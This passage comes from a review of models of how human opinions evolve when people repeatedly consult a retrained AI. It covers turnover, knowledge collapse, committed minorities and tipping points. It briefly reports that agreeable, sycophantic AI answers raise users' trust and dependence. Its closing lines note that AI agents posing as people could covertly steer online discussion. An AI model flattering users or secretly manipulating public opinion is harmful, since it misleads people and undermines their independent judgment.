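Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied a different belief, about how often the AI is right. In their experiment at Delft University of Technology, 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. In each trial, participants either answered the question themselves or handed it to the AI. They then learned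 the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

A Bayesian benchmark requires knowing how firmly people hold their first estimate. Biswas and colleagues therefore asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. A person who expects to change their estimate a lot has a low starting precision. If $S$ is this precision and $m$ the Bayesian estimate so far, the Bayesian change after outcome number $t$ is

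$$\frac{y_t-m}{S+t}$$

where $y_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but by only 0.52 times the Bayesian amount. For example, someone who expects 70% accuracy with a precision of 10 and then sees three right answers out of ten should lower their estimate to 50%. At about half the Bayesian rate, they would lower it only to 60%. Part of this shortfall may be measurement error, because people's answers to the hypothetical questions are noisy, and noise in the benchmark pushes the measured rate below the true one. The main estimate uses only 3,430 updates because many participants' hypothetical answers failed the quality checks, but looser checks gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49.

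The result counts against full Bayesian updating, but it fits both a slow Bayesian and someone who gives every outcome the same weight. With a starting precision of 4, the Bayesian weight on a new outcome falls from 0.2 in the first trial to 0.07 in the tenth. Someone who used a fixed weight of about 0.07 would also appear to update at roughly half the Bayesian rate. To tell the two apart, one would have to check whether people revise their beliefs by less from trial to trial.

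Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If they ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next about 3 points higher, even though the tasks were unrelated. They handed more questions to the AI when they thought it was more accurate. A model with fixed reliance leaves out this process. In a model that includes it, users would respond to a decline in the AI's quality only after a delay, and a good experience with travel plans could make them trust the AI more on politics.

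Reliance may also grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes an experimental paper by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that agreeable answers increase users' trust in an AI and their dependence on it. If so, a personal AI that agrees with its user would increase the user's reliance on it, and the user could then give more weight to a later disagreement.

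### From a short task to a long loop

Most of these experiments use questions with a correct answer. Participants earn money for correctly guessing the colour of a bag and have no stake in either colour, so the usual reasons for a permanent anchor or identity-protective updating are missing. The results apply more or less directly to models of beliefs about facts, but they are weak evidence about whether people return to their original view on political values.

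Chandrasekhar and colleagues show that in large networks, people who average their neighbors' beliefs can all reach the truth if they pass on their exact beliefs, but can get stuck on a wrong answer if they pass on only a yes or no. A chatbot can express degrees of belief, so the villagers who got stuck when sharing yes-or-no answers are weak evidence that chatbot users would too.

Averages across people can also be ambiguous. Suppose the lower camp in the two-camp example moves from 0.2 to 0.26 on average because one person in five adopts the AI's answer outright and the rest ignore it. If the same people follow the AI in every round, the average stays at 0.26, as it does with a fixed anchor. If instead each person has a one in five chance of adopting the answer in each round, the average rises towards 0.5, as it does under plain averaging. The first round is identical in both cases, so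 only data that follow the same individuals over several rounds can distinguish them. The models also need the distribution of these types of people as an input.

The experiments are also short compared with the loop. The network games lasted about six rounds, the Delft participants saw 30 outcomes, and Jiang and colleagues required at least ten minutes of discussion. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on human answers and showed its output to new people, but did not retrain it on those people's answers. None of these experiments shows what happens to a belief over months while the AI is also changing.

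### Rules a modeller can exclude

For factual questions in all but the smallest networks, a modeller can rule out a population made up entirely of informed Bayesians, because too many people react to guesses that contain nothing new. The modeller can also rule out complete blindness to shared evidence, because Grimm and Mengel's participants corrected for some of it. The modeller then needs to know how large the correction is. In the earlier example with 100 users, a further 31% discount on the AI's claimed precision, made because users know it has learned from people like them, would be enough to prevent lock-in. These experiments do not measure how much people discount an AI's claims for this reason.

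Using a single value of reliance for every source is also hard to defend, because people switched half as often when the same AI was labelled as a person. In the two-camp example, lowering reliance from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the gap after ten rounds of plain averaging from 0.064 to 0.21. A modeller can keep the averaging formula but should take the value of reliance from an experiment in which people knew they were hearing from an AI.

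It is still unresolved whether the anchor and the confidence bound apply to opinions that people care about, and the answer largely determines whether the camps merge. A longer experiment could test both by having participants consult an AI about a political question ten times over several months. The AI's answers would be at randomly chosen distances from each participant's own view, and participants would state their opinion again some months after the last answer. If the AI kept answering 0.5 to people who began at 0.2, plain averagers would finish at 0.47 and stay there. People with the fixed anchor would finish at 0.26 and drift back towards 0.2 after they stopped consulting the AI.

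## Closed and open populations

The two-camp example has a closed population, in which the same people consult the AI indefinitely and learn nothing from anywhere else. In an open population, people or evidence enter from outside. Opening the population can preserve some of the diversity that plain averaging destroys, but it can also speed up the loss, depending mainly on where newcomers get their opinions.

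### Three kinds of openness

A modeller can open a population in three ways:

- Replacement: some people leave and newcomers take their places.
- Evidence: people observe something about the world that did not come from the loop.
- Spontaneous change: people's opinions shift at random, without any message.

Newcomers, outside evidence and random changes in opinion have different effects. Suppose people in the two-camp example update by plain averaging. If newcomers with opinions like the original ones replace 2% of people in each round, some spread survives and the average keeps returning to 0.5. If everyone instead gives a weight of 0.02 to evidence for a true value of 0.8, the average moves to 0.8 and the camps still merge. If each opinion changes at random by up to 0.02 in each round, about 0.4% of the original variance survives and the average can drift.

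The best-known lock-in models are mostly closed. Acemoglu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both model a fixed group of people who receive no new evidence after the start. Qiu and colleagues supply new evidence in every round, but nobody joins or leaves. Tsirtsis and colleagues also fix who uses the AI by drawing the adopters at the start of each simulation, so nobody starts or stops using it later.

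### Replacing 2% of people per round

Suppose everyone consults the AI, and newcomers then replace a random share $d$ of the population. The newcomers' opinions have the original mean and the original variance $V_0$. With a reliance of $\beta$, consulting the AI multiplies everyone's distance from the mean by $1-\beta$, and so multiplies the variance by $(1-\beta)^2$. As long as the average stays at its original value, the variance after the newcomers arrive is

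$$V(t+1)=(1-d)(1-\beta)^2\,V(t)+d\,V_0$$

In the long run, it settles at

$$\frac{V^*}{V_0}=\frac{d}{1-(1-d)(1-\beta)^2}$$

With 2% turnover and a reliance of 0.2, the remaining variance is 0.02/0.3728, or about 5.4%, of the original. In a closed population it is zero.

Most of the surviving diversity comes from people who have just arrived. About 82% of the population has consulted the AI at least ten times, and all of them are within about 0.03 of the middle. Preserving half of the original variance at this level of reliance would require newcomers to replace about 26% of people in every round. At 2% turnover, half of the variance survives only if reliance is about 0.01.

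Turnover of 2% per round means that people stay for 50 rounds on average, or 12.5 years if the developer retrains the AI four times a year. That might be realistic for the users of a particular service. If people leave only after 60 years of adult life, turnover is about 0.4% and only 1.1% of the variance remains.

Turnover also affects how long the effect of a shock lasts. Suppose a news event raises everyone's opinion by 0.1. If the developer then retrains the AI on the shifted opinions, the shift is permanent in a closed population. With 2% turnover, it shrinks by 2% per round and halves in about 34 rounds. If the AI were frozen at 0.5, the shift would halve in about three rounds, even in a closed population. Retraining therefore prolongs the effect of a shock, although it made no difference while the average opinion stayed at 0.5.

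### Where newcomers get their opinions

The calculation assumes that newcomers form their opinions without any influence from the AI. This is plausible soon after an AI's release, but less so once newcomers have grown up with it. The table shows the effect of changing only this assumption, for a large population with 2% turnover. Under anchored averaging, each newcomer's anchor is the opinion they arrive with.

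| Newcomers' opinions | Variance left in the long run, plain averaging | Variance left in the long run, anchored averaging | Half-life of a shock, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 0% | 64% | Permanent |
| Drawn from the original distribution | 5.4% | 65% | 34 rounds |
| The AI's current answer | 0% | 0% | Permanent |
| Spread around the current average, as widely as at the start | 5.4% | 65% | Permanent |

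Under plain averaging, diversity falls slightly faster when newcomers start from the AI's answer than it does in a closed population. Newcomers have a larger effect under anchored averaging because their anchors are at 0.5. The original members never stop disagreeing, but half of them have left after 34 rounds, and the disagreement eventually disappears as the rest leave. The lasting gap between the camps in the anchored model therefore depends on an assumption about newcomers as well as on the updating rule.

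Newcomers who spread around the current average keep opinions diverse, but the average still drifts. If two people are replaced each round in a population of 100, chance differences between the newcomers and the people they replace typically move the average by about 0.14 over 1,000 rounds. If newcomers come from the original distribution instead, the average usually stays within a few hundredths of 0.5. The random drift is negligible in a population of millions, unless newcomers who arrive together share an experience that shifts their opinions in the same direction.

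The same difference appears when the AI has a small bias. Suppose its answer is always 0.01 above the average opinion. After 100 rounds, the average in a closed population has risen by 0.20 and is still rising. If newcomers' opinions are drawn from the original distribution, the average has risen by 0.085 and can never rise by more than 0.098 in total. These newcomers act as an anchor for the population even though no individual has one. If newcomers' opinions are instead spread around the current average, the average rises almost as fast as it does without newcomers.

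### Open multi-agent systems

Engineers study similar problems in networks of sensors, robots or computers, which they call open multi-agent systems. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of openness: agents join or leave (agent openness), tasks appear or disappear (task openness), and agents' goals or abilities change (frame openness). Replacement corresponds to agent openness.

Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse agents who meet in random pairs and both adopt the average of their two values. At each event, a newcomer replaces an agent with probability $p$; otherwise, two agents meet. In a large population, the variance settles at $p$ times the variance of newcomers' values, so if one event in 20 is a replacement, it settles at 5% of the newcomers' variance. The two-camp calculation also rules out full consensus, although the people in it listen to a shared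 AI instead of each other.

Growth can also preserve diversity. Hendrickx and Martin consider a population that nobody leaves, with an average of five meetings between arrivals. The variance of beliefs approaches one sixth of the variance among newcomers. If the same agents had all been present from the start and had the same number of meetings, only 0.7% of the initial variance would have remained. An estimate that ignores the order of arrival would therefore be too low by a factor of about 25.

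Whether variance survives also depends on how the population grows. Some variance always survives if the number of arrivals is proportional to the size of the population. If arrivals come at a constant rate, the variance falls to zero because newcomers become an ever smaller share of the population. For example, if two people join the initial 100 in each round of the two-camp case, about 0.3% of the original variance remains after 1,000 rounds, compared with 5.3% if the population grows by 2% per round. *Bounded confidence model on growing populations* (2023) assumes a constant inflow, so its newcomers also become a smaller share over time.

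Franceschelli and Frasca (2019), in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*, treat arrivals and departures as disturbances. They prove that a system remains stable if these disturbances have a limited effect and its members would draw closer together without them. This helps explain why turnover leaves a small, steady spread under plain averaging. The theorem does not guarantee stability under repulsive influence, which pushes people apart.

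In *Birth and Death in a Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model* (2008), Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues simulated a community in which newcomers replace those who leave. The review *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019) describes opinion clusters that persist under bounded confidence while the people in them change. It also reports that occasional influence across the confidence bound produces consensus if there is no turnover. With turnover, the outcome depends on how often people are replaced and how often influence crosses the bound.

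*Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012) includes a step that gives a randomly chosen agent a new random opinion, and notes that this can represent either a death followed by a birth or a person spontaneously changing their mind. Researchers could not distinguish the two from a series of opinion polls, but they could by following the same individuals over time. The distinction matters for policy because slowing the turnover of users would reduce diversity of opinion only if newcomers are its source.

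### Learning across generations

In models of iterated learning, each generation learns from the previous one and then replaces it. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish (2007) analysed chains of Bayesian learners who share a prior, their beliefs before seeing any data. Each learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its updated probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. In the long run, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever the first generation believed.

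In a simplified model, each generation gives a weight of 0.8 to the previous generation's opinion and 0.2 to a prior of 0.3. A population that starts at 0.8 reaches about 0.35 after ten generations and approaches 0.3, because the starting opinion's influence shrinks with each generation while the prior is added again every time. An AI that shaped people's priors could therefore have more influence in the long run than one that only helped pass opinions on.

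Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, studies what happens when newcomers get their idea of what there is to know from the population they join. In each round, 25 people can each pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI sample that leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples form public knowledge. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so sampling neglected areas becomes more rewarding.

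If the same people stay, public knowledge loses at most the areas that the AI leaves out, and the loss doesn't grow over time. In the generational variant, each new generation assumes public knowledge is the full range and searches only within it, and the AI's cut-off also narrows.

As a rough calculation, suppose knowledge follows a normal distribution and half of all samples come from the AI. The variance of the samples is then about 59% of the true variance. Without new generations, it stays at that level. If each generation mistakes the samples it sees for the full range of knowledge, the variance falls to less than 1% of the true variance after nine generations.

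Peterson's simulated people can adjust their choices, and the loss is smaller. He measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations of ten rounds each, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but the ratio of the printed distances is about 4.4. The printed formula for how people learn from past payoffs also moves their estimates away from what they observed, presumably because of a sign error, so anyone rebuilding the model should check the published code.

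The results depended on whether generations changed at all, but varying how often a new generation arrived, from every 3 rounds to every 20, made little difference. Replacement preserves diversity in the averaging model when newcomers bring outside opinions, but in Peterson's model it turns a limited loss into a growing one.

Generations can also accumulate knowledge. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025), each learner in a chain sees part of the data and the previous learner's prediction. The last learner predicts almost as well as someone who saw everything if the chain is long enough and every stretch of it covers all the data. A central learner connected to many others, an arrangement closer to a shared AI, has no such guarantee. In the worst case, it keeps a fixed error even if its contacts together have all the data, because they pass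 on predictions instead of data.

### Evidence that people have to look for

Many models assume that outside evidence arrives on its own. In practice people have to collect it, and they may stop if they can ask an AI. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a similar problem in 1988. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until too few people are learning anything new, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied.

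In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) add an AI to this model and let people enter and leave. They simulate 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing in each time step. People can look for the best behaviour themselves, which carries a penalty and may fail, or copy another person or the AI without penalty. The AI is right as often as the population is on average. People who have found the best behaviour are more likely to survive, and newcomers inherit a survivor's way of learning.

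The population's average fitness settles at about 0.58, the same as when everyone learns alone. Newcomers bring no knowledge, only a habit of learning alone or copying, so replacement gives the population no new evidence. Replacement also spreads copying, because people who copy are more likely to survive as long as enough others still learn alone.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, connects this to AI systems that learn from earlier systems' output. If fresh human data supply a share $\varphi$ of some body of knowledge, copying preserves a share $\sigma$ of the rest, and a share $u$ becomes outdated in each generation, the share that survives in the long run is

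$$q^*=\frac{\varphi}{1-(1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

This has the same form as the turnover formula, with fresh data in place of newcomers. Le tested the idea by training simple language models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for 12 generations. When each model learned only from the previous one's output, the training text kept 20% of its rare words. It kept 49% when 10% of the text was fresh, although the fresh text alone contained only 15% of the rare words.

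In a second model, Le lets people choose between asking the AI and finding the answer themselves. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it subtracts 0.3, people switch between the two until the AI is right 70% of the time, when both options have the same net benefit. If 5% of facts change between releases and copying is otherwise perfect, keeping the AI at 70% requires about 12% of the training text to come from people who found the answer themselves. As in Rogers's model, people are no better off than without the AI if finding the answer takes everyone the same effort. If they can check the AI's answer with an effort of 0.05 and find the answer themselves when it is wrong, the AI's accuracy rises to 93%. Le checked these results only in simulations of the same model, not with real users.

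*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a related problem. People who work out what to do in their own situation also add a little to what their community knows, and AI advice can replace that effort. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), the predicted knowledge collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the original paper does not measure, and on the increasingly doubtful assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. A modeller who adds a constant supply of evidence assumes that AI does not reduce this effort at all.

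### Evidence that old beliefs outweigh

Users who double-count their own beliefs, as in the Bayesian model of Qiu and colleagues, may end up in lock-in even if they receive evidence in every round. In the earlier example of 100 users and trust weights of 0.12, the 50 observations that a user has made by round 50 make up only about 0.04% of the weight in that user's belief.

Their equations also show what would happen if the true value changed, for example from 0.5 to 0.8 after round 50. After another 50 rounds, the average of a user's own observations is about 0.65. But the belief that the user passes on to the AI moves by only about 0.00003, no matter how long the observations continue.

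Replacing users with newcomers does little to prevent lock-in. In the best case, newcomers tell the AI what they have observed before they hear its answer, so their first statements do not repeat its beliefs. If newcomers replace a fraction $d$ of users each round, the loop's strength of 1.44 is multiplied by $1-d$, and lock-in disappears only if $d$ exceeds about 31%. If newcomers hear the AI first, they immediately adopt its false certainty, and replacement does not weaken the loop.

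Under plain averaging with a fixed weight of 0.02 on the same evidence, the average opinion would be halfway to 0.8 after 34 rounds. A modeller who opens a population to evidence therefore has to specify both how much evidence arrives and how much weight it still carries after many rounds.

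## Differences in susceptibility and committed minorities

So far, everyone in the two-camp example has had the same reliance of 0.2. Real populations include people who consult an AI every day and people who never do. A model that replaces them all with an average person can predict the first round exactly and still be badly wrong about the long run. The least susceptible are committed agents, people or AIs that influence others but never change their own opinion. Whether a few of them can win over a population depends mostly on the updating rule.

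### Why the average person misleads

Suppose half of each camp has a reliance of 0.4 and the other half has a reliance of 0, so the mean reliance is still 0.2. In the first round, the AI's users in the lower camp move from 0.2 to 0.32 and the non-users stay at 0.2, so the camp's average is 0.26, as before. In later rounds, only the users keep moving towards 0.5. Half of the original variance therefore remains permanently, whereas a population of people with equal reliance would eventually lose it all.

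The table compares the gap between the camps' average opinions for three populations with the same mean reliance.

| Reliance | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 40 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for everyone | 0.48 | 0.064 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.4 for half, 0 for half | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If both camps have the same mix of reliance levels $\beta$, the gap between them after $t$ rounds is 0.6 times the population average of $(1-\beta)^t$. This function is convex in $\beta$, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the mean reliance. Using the mean reliance can therefore overstate how quickly the camps merge, but never understate it.

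With a fixed anchor, the same mistake is almost harmless. The users settle at 0.32 and 0.68 and the non-users stay at 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap between the camp averages is 0.48, the same as for identical people. Each person's resting point is a linear function of their reliance, so the camp averages depend only on mean reliance. A modeller who assumes fixed anchors therefore needs little more than the mean, whereas one who assumes plain averaging needs the whole distribution of reliance.

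### Reliance that goes with opinion

Now suppose that the lower camp has a reliance of 0.4 and nobody in the upper camp uses the AI. Mean reliance is again 0.2, and the gap shrinks by 20% a round, just as it does for identical people, so someone who tracked only the gap would see no difference. However, everyone ends up at 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the upper camp never moves and the lower camp follows the retrained AI's answer up to it. A frozen AI would leave the lower camp at 0.5, as in the earlier example where the AI repelled only the upper camp.

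Such a correlation is almost unavoidable when the question is about AI itself. If the lower camp trusts AI and the upper camp distrusts it, the lower camp learns from a system trained partly on the upper camp's text.

For plain averaging with a shared AI and immediate retraining, there is a simple formula for the consensus when everyone has some reliance and listens only to themselves and the AI:

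$$p^*=\frac{\sum_i(\alpha_i/\beta_i)\,p_i(0)}{\sum_i \alpha_i/\beta_i}$$

A person's influence on the consensus is their weight in the training data, $\alpha_i$, divided by their reliance, $\beta_i$. Suppose 1% of people write half of the training text and have a reliance of 0.02, while everyone else has a reliance of 0.2. That 1% then has about 91% of the influence, compared with 50% if everyone had the same reliance. A survey would miss this difference if it measured reliance and writing separately, without linking the two for each person.

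### Mixed confidence bounds

Mixing people with different confidence bounds can produce more consensus than either bound produces alone. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, simulated the Deffuant-Weisbuch model with 1,000 people whose opinions started out evenly spread. Four large clusters formed when everyone had a bound of 0.11, and two formed when everyone had a bound of 0.22. When half the people had each bound, nearly everyone ended up in a single cluster. The usual estimate of $1/(2\varepsilon)$ gives three clusters for the mixed population's mean bound of 0.165. When everyone has the same bound, it has to be about 0.27 before one cluster dominates.

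Closed-minded and open-minded people contribute to consensus at different times. Early on, closed-minded people in the middle stay there, when open-minded people in the same position would already have joined a cluster on one side or the other. Later, open-minded people in the outer clusters are still influenced by this central group, so they move towards it and gradually bring their closed-minded neighbours with them. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014) also finds that a mixed population can reach consensus at confidence bounds too low to produce it in a uniform population.

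However, the opinion people settle on becomes harder to predict. When Lorenz reran the mixed population with the same starting opinions but different random meetings, two clusters remained, and both drifted towards 0. In a Hegselmann-Krause run with 50 people, five open-minded people drew everyone to an extreme opinion on the opposite side from where those five had started. When he made a different five people open-minded, they ended up stuck between two clusters whose members ignored each other. A single run of such a model is therefore weak evidence for where a population will end up.

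In the two-camp example, if half of each camp has a bound of 0.25 and the other half has a bound of 0.35, the long-run effect is the same as if half of each camp did not rely on the AI, so half of the variance remains. Lorenz's effect occurs only when people also talk to each other.

### Committed agents under averaging

The upper camp that never uses the AI is already a committed group. A much smaller one is enough under plain averaging. Let a share $c$ of the population always say 1, while the rest start in the two camps with a reliance of 0.2. If $m$ is the average opinion of the ordinary people, then

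$$m(t+1)=m(t)+0.2\,c\,[1-m(t)]$$

This average keeps rising until it reaches 1, however small $c$ is. The same happens without an AI on any network in which everyone can hear the committed person, directly or through others. When people have no anchor, even a tiny influence accumulates, as a constant bias in an AI's edits does.

The size of the committed group affects only how fast the average moves toward 1. With one committed person in 100, the average takes about 346 rounds to get halfway to 1, which is nearly 87 years if the developer retrains the AI four times a year. With ten in 100, it takes 34 rounds, or between eight and nine years. Under the formula, one committed person eventually brings everyone to 1, but too slowly to matter much over any period a modeller is likely to care about.

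With fixed anchors, committed people only shift the average. If 10% of people are committed, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.512 in the long run. Doubling the group roughly doubles the shift, and no group size produces a sudden change.

### A tipping point at 10%

A tipping point requires a rule under which people resist a rare opinion and give in to a common one. The best-known example is the naming game, in which people hold one of two opinions, A or B, or both at once. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, start with everyone holding B except for a committed group that always says A. Each step works as follows:

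1. A randomly chosen speaker says one of the opinions they hold to a random listener.
2. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, they add it to the one they have.
3. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion. Committed people never drop A.

Someone who holds only B must encounter A twice to convert. While A is rare, most people who have picked it up encounter B again before they encounter A a second time, and they drop A. As the committed group grows, more people hold both opinions for longer and pass A on to others, until B can no longer persist.

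In a large, fully mixed population, everyone converts once the committed group exceeds about 9.8% of the population. Just below that size, around 65% of the population still hold only B. Xie and colleagues show that the time to full conversion grows exponentially with population size below the threshold but only logarithmically above it, so a large population below the threshold will, for practical purposes, never fully convert.

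The next table compares the three rules. The averaging columns show the ordinary people's average opinion, which starts at 0.5, and the last column shows the share of ordinary people who still hold only the old opinion.

| Committed share | Plain averaging, round 40 | Plain averaging, long run | Fixed anchors, long run | Naming game, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 1 | 0.501 | 99% |
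| 5% | 0.67 | 1 | 0.506 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1 | 0.512 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.529 | 0% |

Small changes to the naming game move the threshold. The threshold falls to about 7.2% if only listeners change their opinions, as in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller committed group is enough when everyone else is split between many opinions. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold ranges from 10% to 40% when people differ in how committed they are. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, varied two parameters of the rule continuously and found that a threshold always remained. Within this family of models, the existence of a tipping point is therefore a robust result, though it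 does not always occur at 10%.

### A tipping point near 25%

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) changed one rule of the naming game so that a speaker uses whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 interactions as a listener. They describe the model as otherwise identical to that of Xie and colleagues. The change raises the committed-minority threshold from about 10% to 24.2%.

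A short calculation shows why. Let $q$ be the share of all statements that use the new name, $C$ the committed share, and $P(q)$ the chance that the new name has the majority among 12 random statements, with ties counted as half. In a steady state,

$$q=C+(1-C)\,P(q)$$

With a committed group of 20%, there is a solution at which ordinary people use the new name less than 2% of the time, because a sample of 12 rarely makes the new name look like the majority. As $C$ grows, their use of the new name at this solution rises slowly, until the solution disappears when $C$ reaches about 24.2%, leaving only full conversion. Longer memories raise this threshold because they make misleading samples rarer. In the simulations, it is a little over 10% for a memory of four interactions and about 40% for a memory of 100.

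The experiment that tested this involved 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and asked both to name a face in a photograph. They gained ten cents if they gave the same name and lost ten cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began to insist on a different one. Participants couldn't tell who the confederates were and didn't know how large the group was.

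In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, a majority of the other participants adopted it, and in most of these groups between 72% and 100% did. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

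These results are hard to reconcile with plain averaging, under which a minority of 25% should win over the group only about a fifth faster than one of 21%. They also count against a 10% threshold in this game. But they come from ten groups, and the game paid people to match each other. Players had no reason to prefer the old name, and no name was right or wrong. The results therefore apply much better to conventions, such as which term to use for something, than to beliefs about facts or values. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. In their simulations, the threshold falls below 10% when people like the new convention twice as much as the old one.

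Conventions often involve both a private opinion and a public action. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (Raineri, Ye and Zino, 2026) models people who average the opinions they hear, prefer to act as others do, and dislike acting against their own opinion. In a fully mixed population, if people care equally about agreeing with others and about being consistent, and feel no pressure to copy others' actions, the threshold for a committed minority is 33%. Adding equal pressure to copy actions raises it to 41%, and stronger pressure brings it close to 50%. If people instead care eight times as much about agreeing with others as about being consistent, and feel no pressure to copy, the threshold is 10%. Because opinions follow an averaging rule, the tipping point comes from the choice between two actions.

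### Committed people on both sides

Two opposed committed groups can keep a population's opinions from settling. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, study people who meet one at a time and move their opinion part of the way towards the other person's. Stubborn agents, such as parties or media sources, never change their opinion. If the stubborn agents disagree, everyone else's opinions fluctuate forever. Each ordinary person's expected opinion still settles at a weighted average of their contacts' expected opinions, so it depends on where the stubborn agents are in the network.

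The fluctuations disappear when a shared AI reports the exact average. If 5% of people always say 0 and 15% always say 1, everyone else in the two-camp example converges to 0.75 under plain averaging. This result depends only on the ratio between the committed groups, not on the opinions the other 80% started with.

A population's beliefs can also fail to settle because one person contradicts the evidence. Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025), in *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, model a class whose students estimate the quality of an AI tool, which is truly 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students who use the tool update by Bayes' theorem after each assignment. All students then mix their probability distributions with their classmates', moving towards people they trust and away from people they distrust.

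In a class of ten students who all trust each other, everyone eventually learns the true value. If one student, a partisan, always insists on 0.3, the others never settle. Each time a user sees a good score, updating by Bayes' theorem lowers the probability they give to 0.3, but mixing in the partisan's belief restores some of it. The students' beliefs therefore keep two peaks, at 0.3 and 0.8, whose heights vary. A partisan who insists on the correct value instead helps others settle. When only one student uses the tool, such a partisan cuts that user's typical settling time from about 10,000 assignments to 110.

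Bu and colleagues find that one partisan also unsettles a class of 1,000. This is less striking because the larger class still has only one student who uses the tool, so students who bring in evidence are as rare as partisans. The disturbance can also be small. In their example with ten students, the average estimate of a student who doesn't use the tool has a standard deviation of only 0.008 over time. That student fails the strict test for having settled but would give nearly the same answer in every survey.

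The effect of adding a partisan also depends on the updating rule. If all the students distrust each other, a partisan changes nothing, because each student already has opponents with fixed beliefs. The simulations leave out retraining, so the tool's quality stays constant while opinions about it change.

### When the committed agent is a retrained AI

A frozen AI is a committed agent that everyone hears. Under plain averaging with a reliance of 0.2, it brings people halfway to its answer in about three rounds, whereas one committed person in a population of 100 takes 346 rounds. Retraining gives the AI feedback from society and so weakens its commitment. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues assume that stubborn agents get no such feedback.

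How committed such an AI is depends partly on how fast it changes. In the three retraining equations at the start, if people listen only to themselves and the AI and all have a reliance of $\beta$, the AI's first answer has a weight in the final consensus of

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of its old answer that the AI keeps. Suppose the AI starts at 1 and people average 0.5. With a reliance of 0.2 and $\rho=0$, the first answer has a weight of one sixth and everyone ends up at 0.58. With $\rho=0.9$, the weight is two thirds and the consensus is 0.83. Only at $\rho=1$, when the AI is frozen, does everyone end up at 1.

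Part of an AI's answer may also stay the same through every retraining, for example because the developer's instructions require it. Suppose the AI gives weight $k$ to a fixed position and $1-k$ to the current average. Under both averaging rules, this has the same effect on people as committed authors who write a share $k$ of the training text. An AI with $k=0.1$ therefore moves people halfway to its fixed position in 34 rounds under plain averaging, and shifts their average by about 0.01 under averaging with anchors. A developer could estimate $k$ by training the AI on text whose average position is 0.1 higher. If the AI's answer rises by 0.08, $k$ is about 0.2.

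Under a rule with a tipping point, a single AI can have the same effect as a committed minority, because the threshold applies to the share of messages people hear. In the naming game where only listeners update, the threshold is 7.2%, so a frozen AI that supplies 8% of messages tips the population. For a retrained AI, the share of messages must be multiplied by $k$ before it is compared with the threshold. If $k$ is 0.2, an AI that supplies 30% of messages falls short at 6%, while one that supplies 40% reaches 8% and tips the population. This assumes that people respond to an AI as they would to a person, which the experiments with swapped labels give reason to doubt. The result also may not hold for simulated people. Dhayalkar names the share of agents that never change their minds as one predictor of where language models end up, but the stubborn tenth in his simulations, described earlier,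 moved the others only slightly.

The coordination experiment is poor evidence on how people respond to an AI, because participants had no sign that they were dealing with anything other than people. This is true whether the committed minority were computer bots, as *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes them, or confederates, as Centola and colleagues call them. The experiment is more relevant to accounts that pose as people. Centola and colleagues give the example of China's 50 Cent Party, whose members anonymously steer discussions on social media, and an operator could use AI agents for the same purpose.

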